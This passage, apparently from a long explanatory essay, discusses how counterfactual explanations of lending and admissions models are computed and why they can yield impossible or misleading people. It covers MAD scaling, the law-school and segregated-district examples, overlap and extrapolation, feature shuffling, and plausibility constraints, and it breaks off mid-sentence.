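To find the MAD of a feature, we take its median, work out how far each person's value is from it, and take the median of those distances. For incomes of 30, 40, 45, 60 and 200, the median is 45, the distances are 15, 5, 0, 15 and 155, and the MAD is 15. The one very high income has little effect. Dividing by the MAD makes changes to a feature count for less if that feature varies widely. If the MAD were $20,000 for salaries and $2,000 for balances, an extra $5,000 in the bank would count as 2.5 and an extra $25,000 in salary as 1.25, so the search would now recommend the salary increase.

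### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on five students from the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues also used. The search looked for changes that would make the neural network predict exactly 0, which represents an average prediction. Students 1 and 2 already had above-average predictions, so for them it looked for a worse record.

The table gives each feature's actual value, the one the search found when race could take any value, and the one it found when race had to be 0 (white) or 1 (black). The search used plain squared distance.

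| Student | Prediction | Grade average | LSAT score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1, 3.0, 1.5 | 39.0, 39.0, 38.4 | 0, 0.3, 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7, 3.5, −1.6 | 48.0, 47.9, 45.9 | 0, 0.9, 0 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3, 3.5, 5.3 | 28.0, 28.1, 28.9 | 1, −0.3, 0 |
| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4, 2.6, 4.8 | 28.5, 28.6, 29.4 | 1, −0.4, 0 |
| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7, 2.9, 8.4 | 18.3, 18.4, 20.6 | 0, −1.0, 0 |

The first search changes Student 1's race to three-tenths black and Student 2's to nine-tenths. Students 3 and 4, who are black, go past the value for white (0) to −0.3 and −0.4. Student 5, who is already white, goes to −1.0. These values are meaningless, but race is just another number in the network's calculations, and lowering it raises the prediction.

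Changing the race variable also adds very little to the distance that the search minimizes. Student 5 could instead have reached an average prediction with an LSAT score of 34.9, a rise of 16.6 points. That change has a squared distance of about 276, compared with about 1 for the solution with a race of −1.0.

The first repair was to run the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and keep the closer result. Race now has a valid value, but the search changes the grade average instead. Only Student 1's new average of 1.5 is possible on the usual American scale from 0 to 4. The search counts a one-point change in grades the same as a one-point change in the LSAT, although grades span a few points and LSAT scores span dozens. For Student 5, a grade average of 8.4 with a slightly higher LSAT score has a squared distance of about 38, still far below 276.

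The result for Student 2 is puzzling because the first search had found an average prediction at a race value of 0.9, with almost the same grades and LSAT score. So a black student with a similar record should have been much closer to Student 2 than a white student with a grade average of −1.6. If so, the procedure should have changed the race of a white student too.

The second repair was to rescale the features. The next table gives the resulting grade average, LSAT score and race, in that order, with race still restricted to 0 or 1.

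| Student | Squared changes divided by standard deviation | Changes divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 2 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Both kinds of scaling remove the impossible grades. The MAD version leaves every grade average unchanged, so only the LSAT score and sometimes race change. But scaling alone does not prevent impossible values for race. When race could take any value, the MAD version still produced values such as 0.1 and 0.2.

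Wachter and colleagues then turned the last column into sentences. Student 5 learns that an LSAT score of 34.9 would have given an average prediction. Students 3 and 4 would have needed 33.5 and 35.8, and both their explanations add "and you were 'white'". Russell, one of the three researchers, reports in a follow-up paper, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), that 0 stood for every skin colour except black. The network therefore received the same race value for white and Asian students, so the explanations should have said "not black".

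Russell also points out that the MAD of a feature with only two values is always zero, because the median is the more common value. The formula would then divide by zero, so for race Russell replaced the MAD with a multiple of the standard deviation. Six per cent of the students were black, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.24, so a change of race counts as 1/0.24, or about 4.2, before applying the multiple. If half the students had been black, it would count as 2. The search is therefore less likely to change a person's race when the minority is small. Russell warns that if the network had been slightly less biased, the original search might never have changed anyone's race, because raising the LSAT score would always have been a smaller change.

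Russell's own search produces several explanations and stops later ones from reusing the changes made in earlier ones. On a simpler model of the same data, it found that changing race alone would have moved Students 1 and 2 from above average to below.

### Valid values in impossible combinations

These repairs ensure that each value is possible by itself, but not that the values can belong to the same person. The law-school model has only three features, and its final results all describe believable students. Impossible combinations are more likely in Wachter and colleagues' second example, a model of diabetes risk with eight features, including age and number of pregnancies. They kept each feature within its range in the data. If the data include a woman of 21 and a woman with 12 pregnancies, this rule allows a 21-year-old with 12 pregnancies.

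The search can even favour impossible combinations. Suppose a lender requires 20 years of work experience, and a 30-year-old with 8 years applies. Let the MAD be 6 years for experience and 10 for age. Adding 12 years of experience gives a distance of 2. Adding 12 years to the applicant's age as well, to keep it consistent with the experience, increases the distance to 3.2. The search therefore returns a 30-year-old with 20 years of experience, who would have started work at the age of ten.

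Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) give a general account of this problem in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*. With squared distance and a linear model, minimising the objective amounts to finding the most probable counterfactual x′, assuming that x′ follows a bell curve centred on the real person and that its score is near the target. Neither assumption depends on how common a combination of values is in the population. In a simple example, all the resulting counterfactuals lay where the data had almost zero probability.

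Ensuring that each feature has a valid value does not prevent impossible combinations. Russell worked with credit records from the company FICO, in which a feature may contain an ordinary number or a special code, such as −9 for "no record". Statisticians often split such a feature into several columns, and an unrestricted search can then select codes that exclude one another. Russell added constraints that prevent this, so every feature in the result has a valid value. Yet one explanation for a refused applicant combined "no record" for the total number of credit accounts with 15 instalment accounts that had a balance. It came near the end of a long list, and Russell says such later explanations are not suitable for applicants.

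### The same search as an attack

Computer scientists were already using almost the same search to fool models. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. In a well-known case, an image classifier classified a turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues note that one standard attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and they call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

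They saw two differences between these attacks and counterfactual explanations. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a good explanation changes a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world", and that this is at least as important as being close to the original. But their objective measures only closeness and the score, so the separate repairs had to enforce this requirement.

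Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, so an attack can be as sparse as an explanation. Some altered images still fool the classifier after being printed and photographed, so they are possible. Browne and Swift think a change explains a decision only if the changed feature means something to people, as income does and a single pixel doesn't.

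Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A loan applicant who claims two more pets than they own might fool the bank's model, whereas a higher salary might make repayment more likely. The distinction is useful but requires a correct answer to compare with the model's, and nobody can say what first-year grades a student with an average of −1.6 should get.

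Freiesleben also explains why the problem is usually milder for loans than for images. Loan data have fewer features and simpler relations between them, and a search that changes few features often leaves those relations intact. But even a single change can break the relation between age and experience, as it did for the 30-year-old with 20 years of experience.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that the two searches can give identical answers. Suppose the score is linear near the person, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the features. With straight-line distance and suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues adds

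(y′ − f(x)) w / ‖w‖²

to the person's features, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the calculation that added $962 and $4,808 in the loan example. When the target score is 0, it is also exactly the change that DeepFool makes.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on real data and, for each person, ranked the features by how each method changed them. On American census records, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method had an average correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with those from two standard attacks, where 1 means identical rankings. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether companies that issue such explanations are tricking their own models. But their experiments all used straight-line distance, and Wachter and colleagues had recommended the scaled sum partly because it behaves differently. The results show that the search can act as an attack, but they don't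 show that every explanation it produces is one.

### When it is reasonable to ignore relations between features

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent, and they defended this. One purpose of an explanation is to help people find mistakes in their data. If a clerk typed an income of $45,000 instead of $54,000, the applicant's age, savings and job are still correct, so changing only the income is the right correction.

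Their distance even has a statistical interpretation for this purpose. Suppose errors in different features are independent, and an error of size e in feature k has a probability proportional to exp(−|e|/b<sub>k</sub>), where b<sub>k</sub> is the typical size of such errors. The probability of a whole set of errors is then proportional to

exp(−Σ |e<sub>k</sub>|/b<sub>k</sub>).

If we use the MAD for b<sub>k</sub>, the sum equals the distance that the search minimizes. So the closest counterfactual is the most probable set of errors that could explain the decision.

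In one of Russell's examples, an applicant had no external risk estimate on file, and an estimate of 72 would have changed the prediction from bad to good. This explanation is useful because the applicant would know which record to supply.

The defence depends on the errors being independent, though. If a credit agency has merged two people's files, many entries will be wrong at once. Also, the MAD measures how much people differ, not how often clerks make mistakes. Ages vary widely, but a bank that copies them from passports will seldom get them wrong. And a corrected file must still describe a real person, so an applicant of 30 can ignore the suggestion that the bank overlooked 12 years of work.

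Wachter and colleagues also argue that causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. A company would have to work out, for example, how age, pregnancies and body mass index affect one another. This is a good reason not to demand a full causal model before telling someone which entries affected a decision. It is a weaker reason when the person plans to act on the answer, because a change in someone's life can alter several entries at once. They also say that experts such as doctors may need causal models to choose a treatment, and suggest calculating changes in income and career together to keep a counterfactual realistic.

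### A higher income and a new job

Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose this lender adds a person's income in thousands of dollars to eight times their years in the current job, and approves applicants whose total is at least 82. An applicant earns $50,000 and has been in the job for three years.

| | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Total | Decision |
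|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 3 | 74 | Refuse |
| The explanation | 58 | 3 | 82 | Approve |
| A new job at the advised income | 58 | 0 | 58 | Refuse |
| Six months' wait and a $4,000 rise | 54 | 3.5 | 82 | Approve |

The explanation describes an ordinary person whom the lender would approve, but the applicant would not become that person by taking a better-paid job or waiting for a pay rise. A new job would have to pay $82,000, while an applicant who waited for a rise would need just half the advised increase. To match the explanation, the applicant would need an immediate increase in pay at the present job, perhaps from longer hours.

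An applicant who hears only about income may not know that the lender also considers length of employment. Barocas and colleagues note that such a person could change jobs to follow the advice. The advice also leaves out time. This applicant would qualify after one more year in the same job without a rise, so working exhausting hours that year to earn one would be pointless.

### How many dollars equal a year

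In this example, either an extra $8,000 in income or an extra year in the job is enough. To decide which is the smaller change, the search needs an exchange rate between dollars and years. Dividing by the MAD gives a rate that depends on who happens to be in the lender's data. Barocas and colleagues imagine that one lender's data make a year equal to $5,000, while a competitor's make it equal to $10,000. At the first rate, $8,000 equals 1.6 years, so the lender would recommend another year in the job. At the second, it equals 0.8 years, so the competitor would recommend the higher income to the same applicant.

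More data would not solve this, because the spread of a feature shows how much people differ, not how hard it is for one of them to change. Barocas and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is how much money, effort or time a change takes, which also varies from person to person. Someone with a job offer can raise their income next month, while someone caring for a parent may be unable to. Researchers often fail to separate difference from difficulty. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* observes that definitions of the distance between two people and of the effort a person must make may be used interchangeably, and *PAR* (2026), a recent method for generating recourse, still measures similarity by the MAD-weighted sum.

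Whether closeness helps people may depend on what they want to do. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that players of an abstract game learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones, although both groups rated the explanations about equally useful. This supports using close counterfactuals to teach people how a system responds, but it is little evidence about loans, where the applicant has to carry out the change.

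Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to choose between pairs of changes that would secure a loan. In each pair, one change was smaller by an ordinary distance measure, and the other was smaller when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants preferred the change that was smaller without weights in about 64 per cent of cases, so the weighted measure matched their preferences less often than the unweighted one. When ranking the five features by which they would prefer to change, one participant put credit score second and another put it last.

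In a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each participant, and limits beyond which they would reject a change. These estimates predicted participants' choices with 84 per cent accuracy. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the method requires each applicant to answer questions first. A lender could try to infer the answers from data about the applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade people's privacy in order to respect their autonomy.

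## What a model's answer about an unseen combination can prove

A bank can get a score from its model for any list of numbers, including those for a 30-year-old with 20 years of work experience, or even with 35, which is impossible. Searching for the smallest change that would alter a decision can produce such combinations, and so can flipping an attribute. How much the score proves depends partly on why the combination is missing from the data.

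### Why a combination may be missing

Some combinations contradict the definitions of the features. Nobody can have worked for more years than they have lived, so a record of a 30-year-old with 35 years of experience must contain a mistake.

Other combinations are impossible in nature. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, recount a thought experiment by Niki Kilbertus about a pregnant applicant who is turned down. Would the answer have been different if she had been a man? If we change only her sex, we have to imagine a pregnant man, and the comparison loses its meaning. In *Phillips*, the court could compare mothers of young children with fathers of young children, but a pregnant woman has no such counterpart. We could imagine a man who isn't pregnant, but then we have changed two things, and the pregnancy alone may explain the difference. (Much depends on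 what the entry for sex records. Transgender men can become pregnant, so if the entry records gender, the combination is only rare.)

A third group of combinations is rare because society is unequal. Neither definitions nor biology rule out a white resident of a segregated black neighbourhood, but Popoola and Sheppard (2025) observe in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode can produce a person who "may not exist statistically". They attribute this to segregation and redlining, the former practice of denying mortgages to people in black neighbourhoods.

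All these combinations lie outside the support of the data or at its very edge. Comparing groups also requires overlap, which means that people from both groups must occur at each combination of the other features. If x stands for those other features, the condition is

0 < P(white | x) < 1.

The corresponding condition for sex fails for pregnant applicants, because the probability that one of them is male is zero. No 30-year-old has 35 years of experience, so that combination leaves nobody of either sex to compare. In a segregated district the condition may technically hold, but the probability is so close to zero that the condition is of little practical help.

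### Two models and four white borrowers

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past borrowers. In one district, 160 of 400 black borrowers repaid, as did 2 of 4 white borrowers. The bank trains two models on these records and plans to approve anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.5. Both models give black residents of the district 0.4, and each person who lives elsewhere gets the same score from both. Model L gives white residents of the district 0.2, and Model H gives them 0.8.

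Model L predicts that all four white borrowers will default, and Model H predicts that all four will repay. Each is right about two of them, so the two models have exactly the same overall accuracy. A finer measure is the probability that each model assigned to what the four people did:

Model L: 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.0256

Model H: 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.0256.

This is also a tie. With two repayments among four people, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true repayment rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent, which includes both 0.2 and 0.8. If three of the four had repaid, the finer measure would favour Model H by 16 to 1, but the models' overall accuracy would differ by only 0.02 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

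Both models refuse all 400 black residents. If an auditor changes their race to white, Model L still refuses all of them and Model H approves them all. The auditor would conclude that Model H refused all 400 because of their race, and that race made no difference to Model L's refusals. Yet the models give the same score to 9,996 of the 10,000 borrowers.

More data could settle which model is right about white residents, though no amount would help with pregnant men. Among 20 more white borrowers from the district, Model L predicts about 4 repayments and Model H about 16. But a bank that adopts Model L will refuse these people and never find out how many would have repaid. Popoola and Sheppard mention that lenders observe repayment only by the applicants they approve.

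Researchers can also fill the gap with an assumption. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) presents a method that assumes the effects of protected attributes and of other features add up. If white borrowers elsewhere repay 10 percentage points more often than comparable black borrowers, the method applies the same difference in the district and gives a white resident 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. That is just enough for a loan, but the figure comes almost entirely from people who live elsewhere. Rehill considers the assumption the safest one because past researchers often mistook the results of poor measurement for innate differences between groups.

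### How far a question lies from the data

The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that the room for such disagreements grows with distance from the data. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same answer at a point x* where data are plentiful. Suppose that their answers never change by more than s₁ and s₂ per unit of distance. Then, at any other point x, their answers differ by at most about

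(s₁ + s₂) × ‖x − x*‖,

where ‖x − x*‖ is the distance between the two points. If two models of income can each rise or fall by at most $3,000 per year of schooling, they can differ by $6,000 one year away from the data and by $60,000 ten years away.

This is an upper limit, and two models may still agree far from the data. The proof excludes models whose answers jump, so it gives no such limit for random forests, which average many decision trees and change their answers in steps.

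The usual confidence intervals widen away from the data, but they are calculated as if the model's form were correct. In an example from King and Zeng, a linear model that predicts $1,000 more income from one more year of education also predicts $50,000 more from 50 more years. King and Zeng wanted a check that would catch less obvious cases without having to compare many models.

Their check uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. For one feature, this is the range from the lowest value to the highest, and for two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A combination lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of real records. Every real person has worked for fewer years than they have lived, so every average of real people has too. The 30-year-old with 35 years of experience therefore lies outside the hull.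 The pregnant man also lies outside it if every pregnant person in the data is a woman.

King and Zeng applied the check to 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year. They changed democracies into autocracies and autocracies into full democracies while leaving other features alone, much as an attribute flip does with people. An autocratic Canada in 1996 and a democratic Saudi Arabia lay outside the hull, while an autocratic Poland in 1990 and a democratic Hungary in 1989 lay inside. After the change, 17.6 per cent of the autocracies still lay inside, compared with 53.1 per cent of the democracies. The figure for both groups together was 28.4 per cent, so most answers to the much-studied question of what such a change would do relied on extrapolation.

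A combination inside the hull can still be far from any real case. A fractional value for race, such as 0.3, can fall inside the hull because it lies between 0 and 1. The white resident of the district is inside it because the bank has lent to four such people. King and Zeng therefore also measure how much of the data lies near the combination. For each record, they divide the difference from the combination on each feature by that feature's range, then average the results. About a quarter of the records lay within roughly 0.1 of the democratic Hungary, but almost none lay that close to the democratic Saudi Arabia.

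This measure is less helpful for attribute flips. If the bank uses ten features, a white resident is only 0.1 away from a black resident who is otherwise identical. All 400 black borrowers could count as nearby, although they provide no direct evidence about how white residents repay.

Critics proposed alternative measures that rely on further assumptions about how the data arose. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, conceded that their checks may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but the assumptions cannot be tested with observational data. A bank could answer questions outside its data if it knew from an established theory how race and district affect repayment, but it is hard to think of a bank that knows this.

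### Shuffled features and isolated pockets

The same difficulty affects a common way of measuring how much a model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles that feature's values among the people in the data and sees how much worse the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

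They measured the consequences on artificial data with ten features whose true effects they had chosen. Five of the features had equal effects, and shuffling ranked those five as equally important when all ten features were independent. When the researchers gave two of the five a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked this pair above the other three for random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20 per cent larger. For linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

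A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended on one feature but not on another strongly correlated with it. The random forests learned this well in regions with data. Outside those regions, where shuffling had moved many of the test points, their predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature. The neural networks went wrong differently, with predictions that varied much more from one trained network to the next. Hooker and Mentch add that Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations may have a similar problem, though they did not test this.

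One recommended alternative is to train a new model without the feature and see how much accuracy falls. This avoids impossible people but doesn't show how the existing model uses the feature. If district is a good substitute for race, a new model without race may be just as accurate, even if the bank's existing model penalises black applicants directly. Another is to draw new values for the feature that fit the rest of each person's record. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also rejects unrestricted shuffling and proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

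In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) ask whether a counterfactual explanation is connected to a real case. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified person in the training data and the model's decision stays the same along that path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region, such as a small pocket of approvals that contains no real borrower who repaid. In one illustration, two models were each 78 per cent accurate on the same test data but made questionable predictions in different regions.

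Laugel and colleagues searched for such pockets around individual cases in several datasets. Depending on the dataset, 29 to 81 per cent of the cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure was for data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. They then tried three explanation methods on the riskier cases, in which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 per cent of the resulting explanations were still justified. The lowest figure, 63 per cent, came from a small dataset about iris flowers.

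A justified counterfactual can still describe an impossible person. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, never produces isolated pockets of approval. But if such a model approves a real 55-year-old with 35 years of experience, it may also approve a 30-year-old with 35 years of experience, and applicants of every age in between.

### The score is still a fact about the model

The result of an attribute flip is still true of the model. If the bank adopts Model H, it will refuse black residents of the district and approve white residents whose records are otherwise the same. The bank may protest that it had only four white borrowers there, and that the score of 0.8 is an accident of training. But the bank would then be admitting that it would treat the two groups differently without evidence that they differ. The auditor's claim about the model holds even though the shortage of data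 makes the model's prediction about white residents less reliable.

If the auditor changes only the entry for race and the score changes, the model uses race directly. This holds even when the combination of variables is impossible. For example, a model that gives a pregnant man a different score from an otherwise identical pregnant woman must be using sex. But it might use sex only for combinations that no applicant will ever have. The auditor can check by also changing the sex of applicants who are not pregnant.

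The model's answer is much less informative when the score stays on the same side of the pass mark. A bank that adopts Model L can say that race made no difference to the 400 refusals, since it would have refused the same applicants had they been white. But it has hardly ever had to decide on a real white applicant like them. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed that two models can behave identically on all the data and still produce very different explanations, because training leaves their behaviour elsewhere largely undetermined. A company can therefore easily get a reassuring answer about kinds of applicant it hardly ever sees, without changing its decisions about the people who do apply.

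A model's answer about a pregnant man can falsely reassure an auditor. Suppose an employer's model rejects everyone who is pregnant. If the auditor changes only a pregnant applicant's sex from female to male, the model still rejects the application, so sex seems irrelevant. Yet the rule rejects only women. Changing the entry for pregnancy and leaving her sex alone would reveal the rule immediately.

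### When discrimination explains the rarity

A bank might argue that a white resident of the district is too implausible for anyone to test the model on. If courts accepted this, banks would be better protected in more segregated districts, because an auditor could test the model in a mixed district but not in an entirely black one. Kohler-Hausmann made a similar complaint about judges who refuse to hear a discrimination claim unless there is a matching white person.

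The bank may also have helped to make white residents rare in the district. If it used to refuse mortgages to black families who wanted to live elsewhere, some of them will have stayed. The bank would then be relying on a result of its own past conduct when it called a white resident implausible.

The standard statistical remedy can have the same effect. King and Zeng explain that researchers whose data lack overlap can either extrapolate or drop the people who have no counterparts, and that dropping them changes the population under study. Here the researchers might drop the district, analyse the other 9,596 borrowers, and correctly find that the bank treats black and white people alike in the rest of the city. That finding would not apply to the 400 people who may have the strongest complaint.

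The argument from injustice is a good reason to keep testing the model on white residents, but it doesn't show how many of them would repay. Segregation explains why the bank has only four records, but it provides no further evidence about repayment. It may still affect who should bear the burden of proof. A regulator could reasonably ask the bank to justify the difference between its scores for black and white residents, rather than ask a refused borrower to prove that the difference is wrong.

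The argument applies only where a fairer society would have included people with the unseen combination. It doesn't justify asking a model about pregnant men or people who started work before they were born.

### Matching applicants with real people

Popoola and Sheppard avoid invented people by matching each applicant to a real one instead of changing the applicant's race or sex. They choose a set of financial features, such as income and debt. Among people of the other race or sex who had the same actual outcome, they select the one whose financial features are closest to the applicant's. Counterfactual situation testing also uses real people, but it first calculates a new profile with a causal model.

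Popoola and Sheppard compare the reasons behind the two matched people's decisions as well as the decisions themselves. For each person, they calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the score relative to an average applicant. They scale the two lists of contributions to the same length and measure how far apart they are, from 0 for identical reasons to 1 for opposite ones. They use the term "hidden bias" for cases where two matched people get the same decision for sufficiently different reasons.

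The table compares an ordinary neural network with one they trained to make the reasons more alike.

| Data | Difference in reasons: ordinary model | Difference in reasons: trained to reduce it | Hidden bias: ordinary model | Hidden bias: trained to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, by sex | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| US census incomes, by sex | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
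| US mortgages, by race | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| Artificial data | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

For mortgages, the paper's text gives 0.26, but its results table gives 0.159. On the three real datasets, the special training lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.011 to 0.022. Three existing methods for making outcomes fairer did not help on the German data, where they left about 90 per cent of people with hidden bias.

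Popoola and Sheppard write, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity". The match is another person with a different life, and even the financial features are only similar. These differences affect the results more than the term "hidden bias" suggests. Suppose a model adds income and savings, giving them equal weight for everyone. One applicant is $10,000 above average in income and $2,000 above in savings, and the match is $8,000 and $4,000 above. Both total $12,000 above average, so they get the same score. The difference in reasons is still about 0.13, even though the model applies the same rule to both.

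The artificial data suggest that such differences matter. Popoola and Sheppard made the true outcome depend only on financial features that were independent of group. The ordinary model predicted the outcome almost perfectly, yet they counted hidden bias in 38.9 per cent of cases. Some of these cases may only reflect imperfect matches. A useful control would be to match each applicant with someone from the same group and see how much the reasons still differ.

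Matching also cannot replace the flip as a test for direct use of race. Popoola and Sheppard leave addresses out of the financial features, so the match for a black resident of the district will usually be a white person who lives elsewhere. If the bank refuses one and approves the other, the cause could be race or the district. The comparison does show that two people with similar finances got different decisions, and a real person is more convincing evidence of that than an invented one.

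Somebody still has to decide which features the match should share. In the statistics blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, Jessica quotes Hu's example of Jamal, a black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School. His white counterpart, Greg, might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if we adjust for the gap between black and white students' grades, or a 3.82 at nearby Diamond Ranch High School. Choosing among these matches takes the same kind of judgement about fairness as choosing a school for a white Andre.

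Hu's example describes Pomona as predominantly black and Diamond Ranch as predominantly white. A reader of the post looked up the enrolment figures and found that 1.3 per cent of the students at Pomona and 4.1 per cent at Diamond Ranch were white, so few real students at either school would match Greg.

### Which claims survive

A bank's application form may reject as invalid any record in which a person's years of experience exceed their age. The model's score for such a record then never leads to a decision, so it shows how the model calculates but not what the bank would do. But the bank has no reason to make the form reject a white applicant from a mostly black district, so the model's score for that applicant predicts a decision the bank might have to make.

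| Combination | Claims about the model | Claims about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible by definition: a 30-year-old with 35 years of experience | If changing one entry changes the score, the model uses that entry. | None. The record needs correcting. |
| Impossible in nature: a pregnant man | If changing only the sex changes the score, the model uses sex. If the score stays the same, the employer may still have a rule that excludes only women. | None about how the applicant would have fared as a pregnant man. One can still ask how she would have fared if she had not been pregnant. |
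| Rare because of inequality: a white resident of a segregated district | The score shows what the bank would decide about such a person, and whether it would treat a black resident with the same record differently. | An estimate of whether such people repay, if the bank collects more data or states the assumption that fills the gap. |

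## Ways to keep counterfactual explanations plausible, and their costs

A plausible counterfactual is one whose whole combination of features could belong to a real person and lies within the support, the region of combinations that occur reasonably often in the data. To obtain one, researchers add a condition to the search for the smallest change. If P is the set of people they accept as plausible, the search looks for the altered person x′ that minimises

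d(x, x′), provided that the model approves x′ and x′ belongs to P.

Most methods differ mainly in how they define P.

### Ranges and features that cannot change

The simplest rules set a lower and an upper limit for each feature, keep some features fixed, and let others change in only one direction. For a 30-year-old applicant, the rule for age might be 30 ≤ age′ ≤ 100. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Training* that such rules are easy to add to a search that proceeds by small improvements. When a step takes a feature out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

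These limits apply to one feature at a time, so they still allow the 30-year-old with 20 years of work experience. They can also rule out good options. Altmeyer and colleagues say a lender may treat age as immutable because few people can wait many years for a better decision. But the applicant with three years in the same job needed only one more, and a search that froze every feature that grows with time would have recommended a pay rise of $8,000 instead.

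### Limits on outliers

A stricter rule looks at the whole combination and rejects it if few real people are nearby. One common measure is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. Leaving out a small correction, it is

LOF(x′) = average density around the neighbours of x′ / density around x′.

A value near 1 means that x′ is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. If x′ is four times as far, the value is about 4.

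*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses this factor as a hard limit and discards every candidate beyond a threshold. The paper compares this method with three others on eight datasets. For 100 cases from a dataset of blood donors, its counterfactuals scored 0.85 out of 1 for plausibility, compared with 0.32 for BayCon, one of the other methods. They also required a larger average change, 1.83 compared with 0.82, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. The limit may not explain all of that difference, because ACE is also designed to query the model as little as possible. It used 63 queries per case, while BayCon used 1,091.

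The plausibility score is also questionable. One of the eight datasets, on nursery school applications, contains every possible combination of its features, so no combination is rarer than another. Yet on this dataset ACE scored 1 for plausibility and BayCon 0.37, for changes of the same size.

An outlier limit may also reject unusual but possible combinations, such as a white resident of a segregated district, along with impossible ones, such as a 30-year-old with 35 years of experience, because both are far from most of the data.

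### Real cases and paths between them

To explain a rejection, a lender can use a real past applicant whom it approved as the counterfactual, instead of inventing one. That person's combination of variables is certainly possible, but even the most similar approved applicant may differ from the rejected one in many ways.

FACE, a method that Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, also requires a route to that person. It links people in the data who are similar to each other and looks for the chain of links from the applicant to an approved person with the lowest total cost:

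Σ d(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) × w(density between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁).

The weight w is higher where data are sparse, so the method tends to select a longer path through common combinations over a shorter one through regions with little or no data. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph of this kind to find counterfactuals for whole groups and compare how the groups fare.

A chain of similar people does not show that anyone has changed from one position in it to the next. Many 45-year-olds have degrees and many do not, so two people who are otherwise similar may be close together in the chain. But most of those with degrees earned them in their twenties, and the applicant may be unable to stop work and study now.

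### Generative models

Other methods first train a second model to imitate the data. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses each person's features into a short code z and learns to rebuild the features, g(z), from the code. REVISE, a method from 2019, searches among the codes instead of the features. In outline, it minimises

loss(f(g(z)), y′) + λ d(x, g(z)),

where the loss measures how far the score of the rebuilt person is from the desired result y′. If the second model has learned the data well, every code produces a believable person.

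The autoencoder may not have learned well how variables go together for unusual people. Suppose a 60-year-old applicant became a nurse two years ago. If nearly all nurses of that age in the data have decades of experience, the autoencoder may reconstruct the applicant with 30 years of it. The explanation will then include 28 extra years of experience that have nothing to do with the refusal.

### Causal constraints and interventions

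In 2019 Divyat Mahajan, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma proposed adding causal knowledge to the search. This can be as simple as a rule that links two features:

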